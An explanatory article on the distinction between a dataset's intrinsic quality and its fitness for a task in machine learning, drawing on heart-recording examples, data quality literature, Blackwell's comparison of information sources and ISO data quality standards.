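# Intrinsic data quality and task fitness in AI datasets

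## What is the difference between a dataset's own quality and its fitness for a task?

In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to train a program or to test how well it has learned. People judge datasets in two ways. One is to look for faults in the data themselves, such as wrong entries, gaps and duplicates. The other is to ask whether the data suit a particular task, so that a program trained on them will work for the people and in the places its developers intend. A dataset can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Because "quality" can refer to either, two people can disagree about whether a dataset is "good" without disagreeing about any fact.

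### Records, labels and the place of use

PTB-XL, the running example here, is a public collection of 21,837 electrocardiograms (ten-second traces of the heart's electrical activity) from 18,885 patients. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) tried out its catalogue of data quality measures on this collection. Each recording, together with its associated data, is one *record*. The *features* of a record are the program's input, here the trace and perhaps the patient's age and sex. The *label* is the answer the program should learn to give, here a diagnosis such as "heart attack" or "normal". People usually supply the labels, and they sometimes make mistakes. Google's *Datasets*, a page of its machine learning course, lists label errors among the common problems of data quality. For records with missing feature values, it advises either deleting the record or filling the gap with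 an estimate.

Developers normally divide their records into a *training set* and a *test set*. Training adjusts the internal numbers of the model (the part of the program that learns) until its answers mostly match the labels in the training set. The developers hold back the test set during training, and the model's score is the share of test records that it gets right afterward.

A *distribution* is how often each kind of record occurs in a set of data, such as records from women, from seventy-year-olds, from one make of machine or with a particular diagnosis. The *deployment context* is the people, places, equipment and period in which the finished system will work. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries on safety certification, treats the dataset as a sample from a population,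 which is every observation that could occur in that context. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution in the deployment context and the distribution in the training or test data. It can come from a new machine, a move to another country or the passing of years.

### One dataset, two judgements

*Intrinsic quality* covers the properties of a dataset that someone can assess without specifying a task, such as how many labels are wrong, how many values are missing, and how many records are duplicates. *Task fitness* is how well a dataset serves a specific task in a specific deployment context. The same dataset's fitness can therefore differ between tasks and contexts, even though its rate of missing values stays the same.

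Take two invented datasets. Dataset A has 10,000 heart recordings, 9,000 from adults and 1,000 from children, and 1% of its labels are wrong. Dataset B has 4,000 recordings, all from children, and 6% of its labels are wrong. (To know those percentages, somebody must have checked the labels against a *ground truth*, a reference that everyone trusts. Suppose they did, and suppose the errors in A fall evenly across the ages.)

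| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong labels | 100 (1%) | 240 (6%) |
| Correctly labelled adults | 8,910 | 0 |
| Correctly labelled children | 990 | 3,760 |

A is clearly better on label errors, and anyone can see this without knowing about hospitals. But a children's hospital may still do better with B. Children's hearts beat faster than adults' and their normal traces look different, so a model trained mainly on adults learns a standard of normal that is wrong for children. B has nearly four times as many correctly labeled traces from children as A.

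But if most of B's 240 errors involve one rare condition that the hospital badly needs to catch, the model will learn to miss it, and A's 990 clean recordings could be the safer choice. The hospital could also add A's recordings of children to B, which gives 5,000 recordings with 250 wrong labels, or 5%. The hospital can't settle this from the error rates, because the choice depends on which mistakes matter to it and how many examples the task needs.

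B contains no adults, so it would be useless to an adult ward even if cardiologists corrected every label.

The gap between a dataset's own quality and its fitness for a task also appears in organisations. *Beyond accuracy* (Wang and Strong, 1996) describes an investment firm whose managers believed their databases had perfect data quality, by which they meant accuracy. But staff who used the data said that some of it arrived too late for their work, and that they could not always tell whether an amount was in dollars, pounds or yen, or in thousands or millions.

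The terminology is inconsistent. Wang and Strong's four categories of data quality include intrinsic quality, which data have "in their own right", and contextual quality, which depends on the task at hand. *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (2024) shows, in its account of earlier work, that the same two terms are used for AI data. Becker and colleagues contrast intrinsic quality with "extrinsic" fitness. Others call task fitness "fitness for use" or "fit for purpose". Specialists in language processing have long made a different distinction between "intrinsic evaluation", which judges a component by its own output, and "extrinsic evaluation", which judges it by its effect on a larger application.

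Writers sometimes conflate the two ideas within a few lines. Delseny and colleagues define data quality as fitness for the intended purpose, then propose refining the definition to the absence of defects and noise. The second definition describes a different property more than it refines the first. A children's hospital would lean towards dataset B if it looked for fitness, but would buy dataset A if it looked for the absence of defects.

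### Fitness for use and conformance to requirements

The phrase "fitness for use" comes from manufacturing, where the twentieth-century quality consultant Joseph Juran used it to define the quality of a product. Wang and Strong, citing Juran among others, applied it to data because, they reasoned, the consumer ultimately decides whether a product is good. They defined overall data quality as data "fit for use by data consumers" and made intrinsic quality one part of it.

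Philip Crosby, another consultant, wanted a firmer definition. Brown (1983), in *Quality management*, recounts that Crosby's book *Quality Is Free* (1979) complained that people used "quality" to mean goodness or relative worth. Brown adds that the word had since come to cover entire value systems, as in "quality of life". Crosby argued that a business must define quality precisely to manage it, and he defined it as conformance to requirements. Management must set those requirements so that everyone knows what to deliver and nobody falls back on opinion, according to UMass Lowell's *Philip B. Crosby*, a summary of a later Crosby book. In 1984, David Garvin's *What Does “Product Quality” Really Mean?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, sorted the competing definitions into five approaches, with Juran's under the user-based approach and Crosby's under the manufacturing-based one.

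Juran's definition of quality corresponds only partly to task fitness, and Crosby's only partly to intrinsic quality. SPC for Excel's *What is Quality?* explains that Juran's idea of quality included both the features that meet a customer's needs and freedom from deficiencies, so it had room for both judgements. What Crosby's definition measures depends on who writes the requirements. Dataset A meets the requirement "no more than 2% wrong labels" and B does not, but only B meets the requirement "at least 3,000 recordings of children". Requirements written with no task in mind provide a check on intrinsic quality, while those written for the children's hospital provide a check on fitness that is as good as the writer's understanding of the hospital.

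Juran and Crosby differ most in how a buyer finds out whether a dataset is good. A buyer who follows Juran can build the system and see whether it works, without ever opening the dataset. Crosby's approach requires the buyer to check the data against a list of requirements, but the buyer can do this before anyone builds anything.

Machine learning causes problems for both methods. The list is often incomplete because developers turn to machine learning when they cannot write down everything they want. Delseny and colleagues give the example of pedestrian detection. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" makes the requirement vague, because someone must then define a person in terms a camera system can use. In such cases the examples have to fill in what the words leave out, so the white paper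 treats the dataset as part of the system's specification. But then an inspector who checks the data against the requirements is relying on a list that the data were supposed to complete.

### Why a good score does not prove good data

AI developers more commonly judge data by results. They train a model and take a high score as a sign of good data and a low one as a sign of bad data. Becker and colleagues argue that this inference is unsafe. The score can change while the data stay the same, because it also depends on the model's architecture (its internal design), the settings its developers chose before training, and the procedure that adjusts its internal numbers.

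The textbook account of error that Delseny and colleagues give makes the point more exact. Write *f* for the perfectly correct rule from recordings to diagnoses, which nobody knows. Let *h\** be the rule closest to *f* among all those that the chosen kind of model can express. Let *ĥ* be the best rule that anyone could get out of the training set at hand, and *h′* the rule that the training procedure in fact arrives at. If *d* measures the distance between two rules, then

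*d*(*f*, *h′*) ≤ *d*(*f*, *h\**) + *d*(*h\**, *ĥ*) + *d*(*ĥ*, *h′*).

The terms on the right are the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error. The choice of training data affects the estimation error, while the approximation error depends on the kind of model and the optimisation error on the training procedure. A score reflects, at best, only the total on the left. Suppose a model gets 12% of its cases wrong and the errors simply add up. Poor data might account for eight of those points and everything else for four, or the data might account for two and an unsuitable model for ten. The score is 88% in both cases, but the first team should work on its data and the second on its model.

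Even the total score is only as trustworthy as the test set. Suppose a developer trains a model on part of dataset A and tests it on the rest, which is nine-tenths adult. If the model is right for 96% of the adults and 60% of the children, it scores 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 60 = 92.4%. This respectable score is a poor guide to how the model will perform in a children's hospital. Becker and colleagues note more generally that high test performance does not guarantee good results in the clinic if the test data do not reflect the conditions there.

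They add that accidental marks in the data can raise a score, and that better data can lower it. If a clinic recorded most of its heart attack patients on one machine, a model could learn to recognise that machine's electrical hum and do very well on test recordings from the same clinic. Recordings from a wider range of patients, with more of the rare conditions, are harder to classify, so the overall score may drop even as the system becomes more robust and more useful to doctors. A developer who judged the data by that score would reject the better data.

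The argument is stronger against using a score to measure a dataset's intrinsic quality than against using it as evidence of fitness. If the test recordings come from the children's hospital itself and doctors there have labelled them carefully, a high score is strong, direct evidence that the system works in that hospital. It is still unclear how much the training data contributed to that result. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by keeping the model and its settings fixed and changing only the training set, although their finding may not hold for other models.

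Becker and colleagues conclude that people should also assess data directly, without using a model. They support this with reasoning and earlier literature. In their own trial on PTB-XL, they measured the data but left for future work how each measurement affects a model's performance. They acknowledge that there are as yet no established *thresholds*, values at which a measurement counts as acceptable, and that these would probably differ from one use to another. A hospital can learn without training a model that 6% of the labels in dataset B are wrong, but it can't learn from the dataset whether 6% is too many for its purposes.

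## Does a dataset have any quality apart from its use?

Checking dataset B against trusted diagnoses will show that 6% of its labels are wrong, whichever hospital later buys it. Nobody disputes that such facts exist, but writers disagree about whether they amount to quality. Some hold that a dataset is good or bad in itself, depending on how faithfully it records the world. Others reply that data can only be good *for* something, so a dataset with no intended use has properties but no quality. Mathematical statistics lends some support to both sides, because a few comparisons between datasets give the same result for every use, but most do not.

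### Quality as a faithful record

Wand and Wang (1994), in *Anchoring Data Quality Dimensions in Ontological Foundations*, built the most influential defence of intrinsic quality. (The paper came out in a journal in 1996, the same year as Wang and Strong's account of quality as fitness for use. Richard Wang had a hand in both.)

"Anchoring Data Quality Dimensions in Ontological Foundations" (Wand and Wang, 1996) distinguishes two views of a database. The external view concerns why people need the data and what they do with them. The internal view concerns how someone designs and fills the database once the requirements are fixed. The paper argues that because the internal view does not depend on use, its quality measures mean the same thing in every application and describe properties intrinsic to the data.

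A user could learn about the world by looking at it directly or by reading the database. Wand and Wang call any mismatch between the two resulting views a *data deficiency*. Let RW be the set of possible states of the relevant part of the world, and IS the set of possible states of the database. Recording maps states in RW to states in IS. The database represents the world properly if every state in RW has at least one counterpart in IS and no two states in RW share a counterpart. A reader can then always work out the state of the world from the database.

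Data can fall short of this in four ways:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Wand and Wang's example | A heart database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | A state of the world has no counterpart in the database | A customer database has no room for addresses outside the US | The list of diagnoses omits a rare condition |
| Ambiguous | Several states of the world share one counterpart | One phone number, which could be home or office | "Abnormal" covers both a heart attack and a harmless irregularity |
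| Meaningless | An entry corresponds to no possible state of the world | A trading system shows a total above a limit that traders cannot exceed | A heart rate of minus 40 |
| Incorrect | An entry corresponds to the wrong state of the world | A clerk makes an error in data entry | A heart attack appears as "normal" |

Incompleteness and ambiguity come from bad design. If a form has no field for a diagnosis, for example, even a careful typist can't record one. Incorrect entries come from mistakes in operation. Meaningless entries require both a design that permits them and a mistake that produces one. Designers can make mistakes easier to catch by adding a check digit to each patient number. Most mistyped numbers are then meaningless rather than incorrect, so a computer can reject them.

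The scheme's weak point is the set RW, because somebody has to decide which differences in the world count as different states. Wand and Wang accept this. They say that people assign properties to things "depending on purpose and experience", and they treat quality as relative to requirements that capture what the users really want. A single phone number is ambiguous only if someone cares whether it rings at home or at the office. Similarly, a heart database without ages may perfectly record a world of traces and diagnoses, but it is ambiguous if an eight-year-old and a seventy-year-old with the same trace count as different cases.

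So the intended use affects which description of the world somebody chooses. Once it is chosen, an adult ward and a children's hospital must agree on whether the record matches it. This gives intrinsic quality a real but narrow basis. Wand and Wang list 26 quality dimensions from earlier literature and find that only seven belong to the internal view. They assign relevance, level of detail and freedom from bias to the external view. They say that whether it matters that data are out of date depends on what the data are for.

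Illari and Floridi, in *Information quality, data and philosophy*, are sceptical of the method. They note that the paper presenting it reads like a mathematical proof, but that it is not always clear where the assumptions come from or how the conclusions follow. They suggest treating the paper as advice from experienced people and judging it by whether it improves practice.

Haug (2024), in *Intrinsic data quality dimensions*, keeps the idea of comparing states of the world with states of the database but challenges several of the assumptions. Haug formulates three counter-propositions, tests them by analysing faulty mappings and by a case study, and arrives at the dimensions of accuracy, completeness and conciseness. These dimensions cover six deficiencies: inaccuracy, incorrectness, meaninglessness, incompleteness, absence and redundancy. Haug drops ambiguity from the earlier list and adds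 inaccuracy, absence and redundancy.

Redundancy is the most telling addition. Wand and Wang had considered redundancy, where several database states represent one state of the world, but did not call it a defect because whether it causes trouble depends on the reader. Suppose a heart database stores a patient's heart attack diagnosis in two places. A doctor who looks up the patient is unaffected, but a program that counts each mention as a separate heart attack gets the wrong total. Two attempts to define quality without reference to use therefore disagree about whether redundancy, whose harm depends on use, is a defect.

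### Quality as a relation to use

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) write in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that quality is "not an intrinsic property of data but a relational one". They credit the idea to Wang and Strong, which is only partly right, since Wang and Strong also kept a category for intrinsic quality. But the general outlook is common. Lukyanenko observes in *What is Data Quality?* that academic definitions have traditionally centred on the needs of data consumers. Gackowski (2006) argued for moving from the internal view to one based on purpose.

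Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning*, a survey of machine learning on devices such as phones and sensors, give the most direct argument. To call a dataset good is to make a value judgement, they reason, and nobody can make one without an objective. In machine learning the objective is a model with low *true risk*, which they write as

*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)].

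Here *X* is an input such as a heart trace, *Y* is the right answer, and *f*(*X*) is the model's answer. The loss ℓ is the penalty for the difference between the two answers, and E is the average over all cases that could arise. On this definition, a dataset is good if it produces a model with low true risk, so the quality of the data depends only on the quality of the model.

They take three conditions from learning theory that together make a good model very likely: the dataset is large, its records are independent of one another, and the records come from the true distribution. From the last two conditions, they derive three kinds of fault. Records can depend on each other, as when ten traces from one patient are counted as ten patients. The sample can favour some inputs over others, which they call attribute skew. The labels can also be wrong.

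Belgoumri and colleagues then object to their own principle. Because it reduces a model's quality to its performance, they say, the faults on their list are all "more or less intrinsic". A model can perform very well on average and still fail a small group, like the imagined model that scored 92.4% overall but was wrong about four children in ten. It can also perform well and still let an outsider reconstruct the private records it was trained on. They therefore amend the definition so that a good model must also meet ethical and social criteria.

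The objection could be stronger, because the original principle already makes quality depend on use. Attribute skew is a mismatch between the data and the place of use, so nobody can find it by inspecting the data alone. Dataset A is badly skewed for a children's hospital but not for a clinic where nine patients in ten are adults. However, the principle does make it awkward to talk about faults. The definition gives no reason to call a wrong label a flaw if it doesn't change the trained model, and the same file can be good data for one kind of model and bad for another.

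Economists and database researchers meet the same question when they try to put a price on data. Castro Fernandez, Subramaniam and Franklin (2020), in *Data Market Platforms*, describe a market in which an arbiter combines sellers' datasets to meet buyers' requests. One buyer, for instance, wants certain columns of data and will pay only for a classifier that is at least 80% accurate. It is tempting, they write, to price datasets by intrinsic properties such as freshness or the number of missing values, but it does not work. They give three reasons:

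- If two datasets solve the buyer's task equally well, it makes no difference that one has more missing values.
- Fresh data are worth less than old data to a buyer who is studying some past date.
- More data are not always better, because variety that matters to the task counts as well.

They conclude that the value of a dataset is "primarily extrinsic" and that an intrinsic property earns money only when buyers ask for it. This is convincing about price but weaker about quality, since a buyer's refusal to pay for a dataset does not show that it contains errors. The missing-values example shows only that the more complete dataset is sometimes no better, not whether it could ever be worse.

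Philosophers of science have drawn similar conclusions from medicine. Canali (2020), in *Towards a contextual approach to data quality*, discusses the ranking of medical evidence by method, with randomised trials (which assign patients to treatments by chance) at the top. Such trials are often impractical or unethical in nutrition research, but this does not mean that all the evidence in that field is poor. Canali also cites Jacob Stegenga's finding that checklists for grading medical studies give inconsistent results, both when different people apply the same checklist to a study and when different checklists are used. Canali takes this inconsistency to support the view that quality varies with context, but it is weaker evidence than the nutrition example, because badly designed checklists would give inconsistent results for an intrinsic property too.

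Darapaneni and colleagues unintentionally show how much of a dataset's quality can be measured without specifying a use. They apply standard quality measures to a public file of 303 heart patients from the Cleveland Clinic, with 14 attributes for each. Six cells are empty, which makes the file 99.9% complete. No entry breaks the rules for its column and no row is an exact duplicate. They report accuracy and consistency as "not assessable", because checking accuracy requires a trusted reference and checking consistency requires another record of the same facts. None of these findings depends on what the file is for, but interpreting its age of 38 years does. They consider that age fine for teaching but disqualifying for clinical work. The European Medicines Agency similarly holds that a research question is needed for a threshold but not for a metric.

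If quality is entirely relative to use, though, it is hard to explain why people praise data that serve many purposes. Canali recounts what the philosopher Phyllis Illari calls a "rock-and-a-hard-place" problem. People define quality as fitness for a purpose, yet they feel that some aspects of it should not vary with the purpose, and they hesitate to call data high-quality if the data suit only one purpose. Illari responds by explicitly linking each dimension of quality to particular uses. Another response is to look for comparisons that hold across all uses, which requires defining a use more precisely.

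### What InfoQ leaves to the data

Kenett and Shmueli (2014), in *On Information Quality*, define information quality, or InfoQ, as the potential of a dataset to achieve a particular goal with a given method of analysis. Shmueli (2013), in slides for a talk with the same title, writes it as

InfoQ(*f*, *X*, *g*) = *U*(*f*(*X* | *g*)).

*X* is the data, *g* is the goal of the analysis, and *X* | *g* (read "*X* given *g*") is the data considered in light of that goal. *f* is the method of analysis, and *U* measures how useful the result is. For the children's hospital, *g* might be to tell heart attacks from normal traces in children. *X* would then be dataset B, *f* would be training a particular model, and *U* would be the share of the hospital's patients that the model classifies correctly. Changing any of the four can change the answer.

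Shmueli asked her audience how much they would pay for data from the auction site eBay. The choices included all camera auctions in 2008, all camera auctions in 2015 (then two years away), and auctions for every kind of item in one month. The question has no sensible answer without a goal. Even a single dataset can serve one goal and fail another. The final number of bids may help explain the price of a camera, but it is useless for forecasting the price before the auction starts, because the number isn't known yet.

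The dataset, *X*, never appears in the formula without the goal, *g*, and Shmueli writes even plain data quality as *U*(*X* | *g*). By this formula, a dataset without a goal has only descriptive features, such as its size, source and missing values.

But we can still use the formula to compare two datasets by fixing *g* and *U* and letting the user choose the best possible *f* for each. If one dataset did at least as well as the other for every *g* and *U*, it would be natural to call it better without qualification. The statistician David Blackwell worked out in 1951 and 1953 exactly when this happens.

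### Comparisons that hold for every use

Suppose the world is in state 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability. A user of source A learns whether the state is 1, and a user of source B learns whether it is 3. (These sources are unrelated to datasets A and B.) Source C is source A with a random 10% of its yes-or-no readings reversed. The table gives the share of correct answers that the best possible guesser would get with each source.

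| Question | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it 1? | 100% | 67% | 90% |
| Is it 3? | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Which state is it? | 67% | 67% | 60% |

With B, a third of the time the reading is "3", so the user knows that the state is not 1 and answers the first question correctly. The rest of the time the state is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so the user is right in half of those cases. The total is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, or 67%, which a user with no source could match by always answering "no".

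Each cell of the table is a value of InfoQ, with the question as *g*, the source as *X*, the best guess as *f* and the share of correct answers as *U*. A scores higher than B on the first question and lower on the second. Neither A nor B contains errors, so counting errors could not distinguish them. C contains errors but still scores higher than B on the first question.

C never beats A, however, and it would not do so on any other question. Anyone who has A can roll a ten-sided die and reverse the reading whenever it shows a 1, which turns A into C. Whatever the owner of C can do, the owner of A can therefore do too. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order (2017)* gives this argument in general form and calls the degraded source a *garbling* of the original. (Wand and Wang use the same word more loosely for any entry that ends up in the wrong state.)

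In symbols, let *P*ᵢ(*x*) be the probability of reading *x* from the better source when the state is *i*, and *Q*ᵢ(*y*) the probability of reading *y* from the worse one. The worse source is a garbling of the better if there is a table of probabilities *K*(*x*, *y*), the same for every state, such that

*Q*ᵢ(*y*) = Σₓ *P*ᵢ(*x*) *K*(*x*, *y*).

For A and C, *K* keeps a reading with probability 0.9 and reverses it with probability 0.1. In state 1, A always gives "yes", so C gives "yes" with probability 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. In states 2 and 3, A always gives "no", so C gives "yes" with probability 0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. *K* must not depend on the state, because the person who adds the noise does not know the state.

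The die argument shows that a garbling is never better than the original. Blackwell's theorem adds the converse, that if one source is at least as good as another for every decision problem, the other must be a garbling of it. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that "every decision problem" means any starting probabilities for the states and any penalties for mistakes.

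*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) outlines a proof of the converse. Each strategy a user might follow can be described by a list of how often it leads to each action in each state. The lists for all the strategies that a source makes possible form a convex set, because a user can choose between two strategies at random. If a second source makes possible a list outside this set, a flat surface separates that list from the set. The numbers that define the surface, one for each pair of state and action, can serve as the payoffs of a decision problem in which the second source gives the user a higher expected payoff than the first.

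A gives the reading "no" in both state 2 and state 3, so no strategy based on A can treat those two states differently. A strategy based on B can, and doing so helps answer the question "is it 3?" Hence B is not a garbling of A, and by the same reasoning about states 1 and 2, A is not a garbling of B. Blackwell's ordering is only *partial*, meaning it leaves many pairs, such as A and B, unranked.

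Extra readings help with some of these shortfalls. If the faults in C are independent, a user who takes the majority of three readings will answer "is it 1?" correctly 97.2% of the time, and with enough readings C becomes nearly as good as A. But no number of readings from A or C will raise the score on "is it 3?" above 67%. *Blackwell Boundaries (2026)* constructs a more elaborate case that can mislead, in which one source meets a known set of necessary conditions for being better than another but does not dominate it at any sample size.

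The theorem applies to datasets if we treat the whole file as a single reading and the unknown facts about hearts and diagnoses as the state. It then ranks the files in two of the three pricing examples. A complete file is at least as good for every use as a copy with some cells blanked out at random, because anyone can blank out cells, though some buyers may gain nothing from the difference. This argument would fail if doctors skipped a test for patients who looked healthy, because the gaps would then carry information. Old and fresh data are like sources A and B. Neither is a spoiled copy of the other, and their ranking depends on the date under study. A larger file that contains the smaller one is never worse in principle, because the user can throw the extra records away.

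Datasets A and B from the two hospitals are the same kind of case as the old and fresh data. A is better for the adult ward and B is probably better for the children's hospital, so neither can be a degraded version of the other.

A quality score can even rise when a dataset loses information. Darapaneni and colleagues filled the six empty cells in the Cleveland file with the most common value in each column, which raised completeness from 99.9% to 100%. They point out that the clinic never recorded these values. Anyone with the original file could produce the filled one, but the filled file alone doesn't show which six values are guesses. By Blackwell's standard, the filled file is therefore no better than the original for any use.

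### The ideal user

All of this assumes an ideal user, who knows how the source behaves, revises probabilities by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating on evidence), and then picks the best action. For example, when source C gives "yes", the ideal user accounts for its 10% fault and calculates an 82% probability that the state is 1. Someone who mistook C for A would be certain that the state is 1 and might bet far too much.

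The guarantee can fail for less than ideal users. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) considers a family of rules for revising beliefs that resemble Bayes' rule in some respects. For every rule in the family except Bayes' rule, there is a decision problem in which a more informative source lowers the payoff.

Learning algorithms are not ideal users either. Suppose the children's hospital trains a model on B together with all of A, which makes 14,000 recordings, 9,000 of them from adults. An ideal user would be no worse off, because it could ignore the adults' recordings if they did not help. A training procedure that weights every recording equally cannot ignore them, so the model may learn an adult standard of what is normal. Adding noise can also improve a real model in some cases.

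Many training programs cannot accept an empty cell, so a team using one of these programs must fill the six gaps in the Cleveland file or drop the patients with missing values. The filled file is more useful to that team than the one with gaps, although an ideal user would have no reason to prefer it.

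## How do data quality frameworks separate the two?

Data quality frameworks give organisations a list of *quality dimensions* to check in their data. Each dimension is a single aspect of quality, such as accuracy or completeness, and most frameworks sort the dimensions into groups. These groups rarely match intrinsic quality and task fitness exactly, although some have similar names, and well-known frameworks sometimes differ in which group they put a given dimension in.

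Matoni, Kesper and Taentzer (2025), in *How to Define the Quality of Data?*, screened more than 8,700 records and found only 35 publications with an original definition of data quality built from dimensions. These publications disagree on which dimensions to include and how to define them. None defines quality for unstructured data such as text, images and video, which many AI systems train on. Wang and Strong's framework is the most cited, with almost three times as many citations as Wand and Wang's, which ranks second.

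### Asking the people who use data

Wang and Strong thought that earlier researchers had neglected the people who use data. Those researchers had picked quality dimensions from experience or, like Wand and Wang, derived them from a theory. Wang and Strong instead borrowed methods from marketing research, where companies ask customers what matters to them in a product. They admitted that nobody can prove from first principles that the resulting list is correct or complete.

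Wang and Strong first asked 25 people working in industry and 112 MBA students with work experience to list every attribute of data quality they could think of. The lists contained 179 attributes, including "secrecy" and "aestheticism". They then sent a questionnaire covering 118 attributes to 1,500 former MBA students and received 355 usable replies. Respondents rated each attribute from 1 (extremely important) to 9 (not important), and they rated "accurate" most important, with an average of 1.77. Factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, reduced the attributes to 20 dimensions. Because they had fewer replies than statisticians recommend for so many attributes, Wang and Strong reran the analysis with different numbers of dimensions, and 14 of the 20 came out the same each time.

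Wang and Strong then ran a two-phase sorting study with 30 people from an evening MBA class. In the first phase, 18 of them each sorted 20 cards, each with the name and description of one dimension, into three to five piles. Wang and Strong compared the piles with four categories they had drawn up beforehand. They moved completeness from one category to another and dropped five dimensions that the sorters had placed inconsistently and that had not ranked highly in the survey. In the second phase, the other 12 people sorted the remaining 15 cards into the four revised categories, and 81% of their choices matched Wang and Strong's.

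| Category | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Believability, accuracy, objectivity, reputation |
| Contextual | Value-added, relevancy, timeliness, completeness, appropriate amount of data |
| Representational | Interpretability, ease of understanding, consistent representation, concise representation |
| Accessibility | Accessibility, access security |

The investment firm's managers, who believed their data were perfect, had considered only accuracy. Their staff complained about late data, which is a problem of contextual quality, and about unlabelled currencies, which is a problem of representational quality.

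Contextual quality changes with the task, so Wang and Strong suggested that databases should let users specify their task. They described a prototype image system for US aircraft carriers. A pilot or planner would indicate whether the job was to plan a strike or assess damage, and then set the location, age, resolution and target type of the images needed.

In the second phase, the sorters chose between descriptions, such as how far the values conform to the true values and how far the data apply to the user's task, and they never saw the words "intrinsic" and "contextual". Wang and Strong first labelled the first of these categories "accuracy", then renamed it "intrinsic" because it held more than accuracy. Two of its dimensions, believability and reputation, can be judged without a task but are not properties of the records. For example, two hospitals with identical copies of a dataset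 could disagree about its reputation.

The move of completeness is also somewhat suspect. Wang and Strong had expected it to belong with accuracy, but only four of the 18 sorters put it there, while 12 put it with relevancy. However, the card described completeness as having sufficient breadth, depth and scope "for the task at hand", and the cards for relevancy and timeliness used the same phrase, so the sorters may have matched the wording. The dimension came from ratings of the breadth, depth and scope of information. Respondents also rated the adjective "complete", but it is not among the attributes that make up the dimension. The study is therefore weak evidence that people regard missing values as contextual.

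### The ISO split between the data and the computer

A different line runs through ISO/IEC's *Software engineering — Software product Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2008), the international standard usually known by its number, ISO/IEC 25012. ISO and IEC, two bodies that publish technical standards, wrote it for structured data stored in computer systems, and completed a review that confirmed it in February 2026. It too has fifteen dimensions, or "characteristics" in ISO's vocabulary. Darapaneni and colleagues list them by group:

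- **Inherent:** accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and currentness.
- **Inherent and system-dependent:** accessibility, compliance, confidentiality, efficiency, precision, traceability and understandability.
- **System-dependent:** availability, portability and recoverability.

*Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025) reproduces a definition of inherent quality as the degree to which data have "the intrinsic potential to satisfy stated and implied needs" under specified conditions. System-dependent quality is the degree to which a computer system achieves and preserves data quality under those conditions. For example, hardware makes data available, backup software makes them recoverable, and migration tools make them portable, according to *iso 25012*, a web page about the standard.

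"System" here means the computer that holds the data, not the task or the AI system that will learn from them. Suppose the children's hospital moves dataset B, the 4,000 recordings from children, to a server with nightly backups. Recoverability improves, but a model trained on the data will be no better. If the hospital then gives the dataset to an adult ward, the data become useless for the new task, but their recoverability and portability stay the same.

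Some researchers have misunderstood the term "system-dependent". The standard's definition mostly covers matters such as backup and portability, not whether the data suit the task. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), a study of data for training programs that predict security flaws, describes system-dependent quality as arising "extrinsically" from "external factors and requirements". It leaves this quality out because industry does not yet use such programs widely. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes system-dependent quality as how far someone can exploit the data's potential in a given usage context.

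Inherent quality also depends partly on use. The standard defines all data quality by the satisfaction of needs, and the inherent side includes business rules for "a given application". *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) describes currentness, one of the five inherent characteristics, as the degree to which data are of the right age. Wang and Strong's card for timeliness has almost the same definition, an age appropriate for the task at hand, but they class it as contextual. As with the Cleveland Clinic file, users can agree on how old the data are without agreeing that this is the right age.

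### What the machine learning standard adds

Darapaneni and colleagues point out that nobody wrote ISO/IEC 25012 for training data. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers analytics and machine learning specifically. Its second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), keeps the three older groups, though without confidentiality, and adds a fourth group of nine "additional" characteristics. Three of these are auditability, effectiveness and identifiability. The other six bear more directly on what a model can learn:

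- *Balance* is how the records divide among categories, such as adults and children.
- *Diversity* is how much the records differ from one another.
- *Similarity* is how much they resemble one another. Reis and colleagues warn that many near-copies can lead a model to fit its training data too closely and do badly on new cases.
- *Relevance* is how well the data suit a particular problem.
- *Representativeness* is how closely the dataset matches the target population, which is the population that the developers want to draw conclusions about.
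- *Timeliness* is how soon after an event the data become available.

This group includes both fitness measures and measures that don't depend on the task. Jung and colleagues sorted the metrics in the ISO standards by what is needed to calculate them. The balance metrics need only the data. The relevance metrics need either trusted reference data or an expert's input, and the representativeness metric needs an expert's judgement. For example, Dataset A has the same balance of adults and children whoever uses it, but its representativeness depends on the target population.

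Reis and colleagues choose characteristics to guide data collection from cars. They say they consider only inherent characteristics, but the four they choose (relevance, balance, diversity and similarity) all belong to the standard's additional group. Their choice may still be sensible for deciding which traffic scenes a car should record, though relevance to a particular driving task is hardly a property of a scene on its own.

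In ISO/IEC 5259-2, the task also affects the acceptance criteria for data. A data quality requirement combines a property of the data with acceptance criteria relative to the "data usage scope", which describes how and where people can use the data in a machine learning task. The limit on wrong labels can therefore differ between two hospitals.

The series' general definition puts more weight on fitness. Reis and colleagues quote it as saying that data have quality if they "fulfill the organization's data requirements for a specific context". This combines Crosby's conformance to requirements with Juran's concern for use. Taken literally, it means that a dataset has no quality until an organisation sets requirements for some context, even though five of the characteristics in Part 2 are "inherent".

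The European standards body CEN approved Part 2 without changes on 18 May 2025, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). National standards bodies had until November 2025 to adopt it nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This obligation does not by itself require AI developers to follow the standard.

### Asking about the task separately

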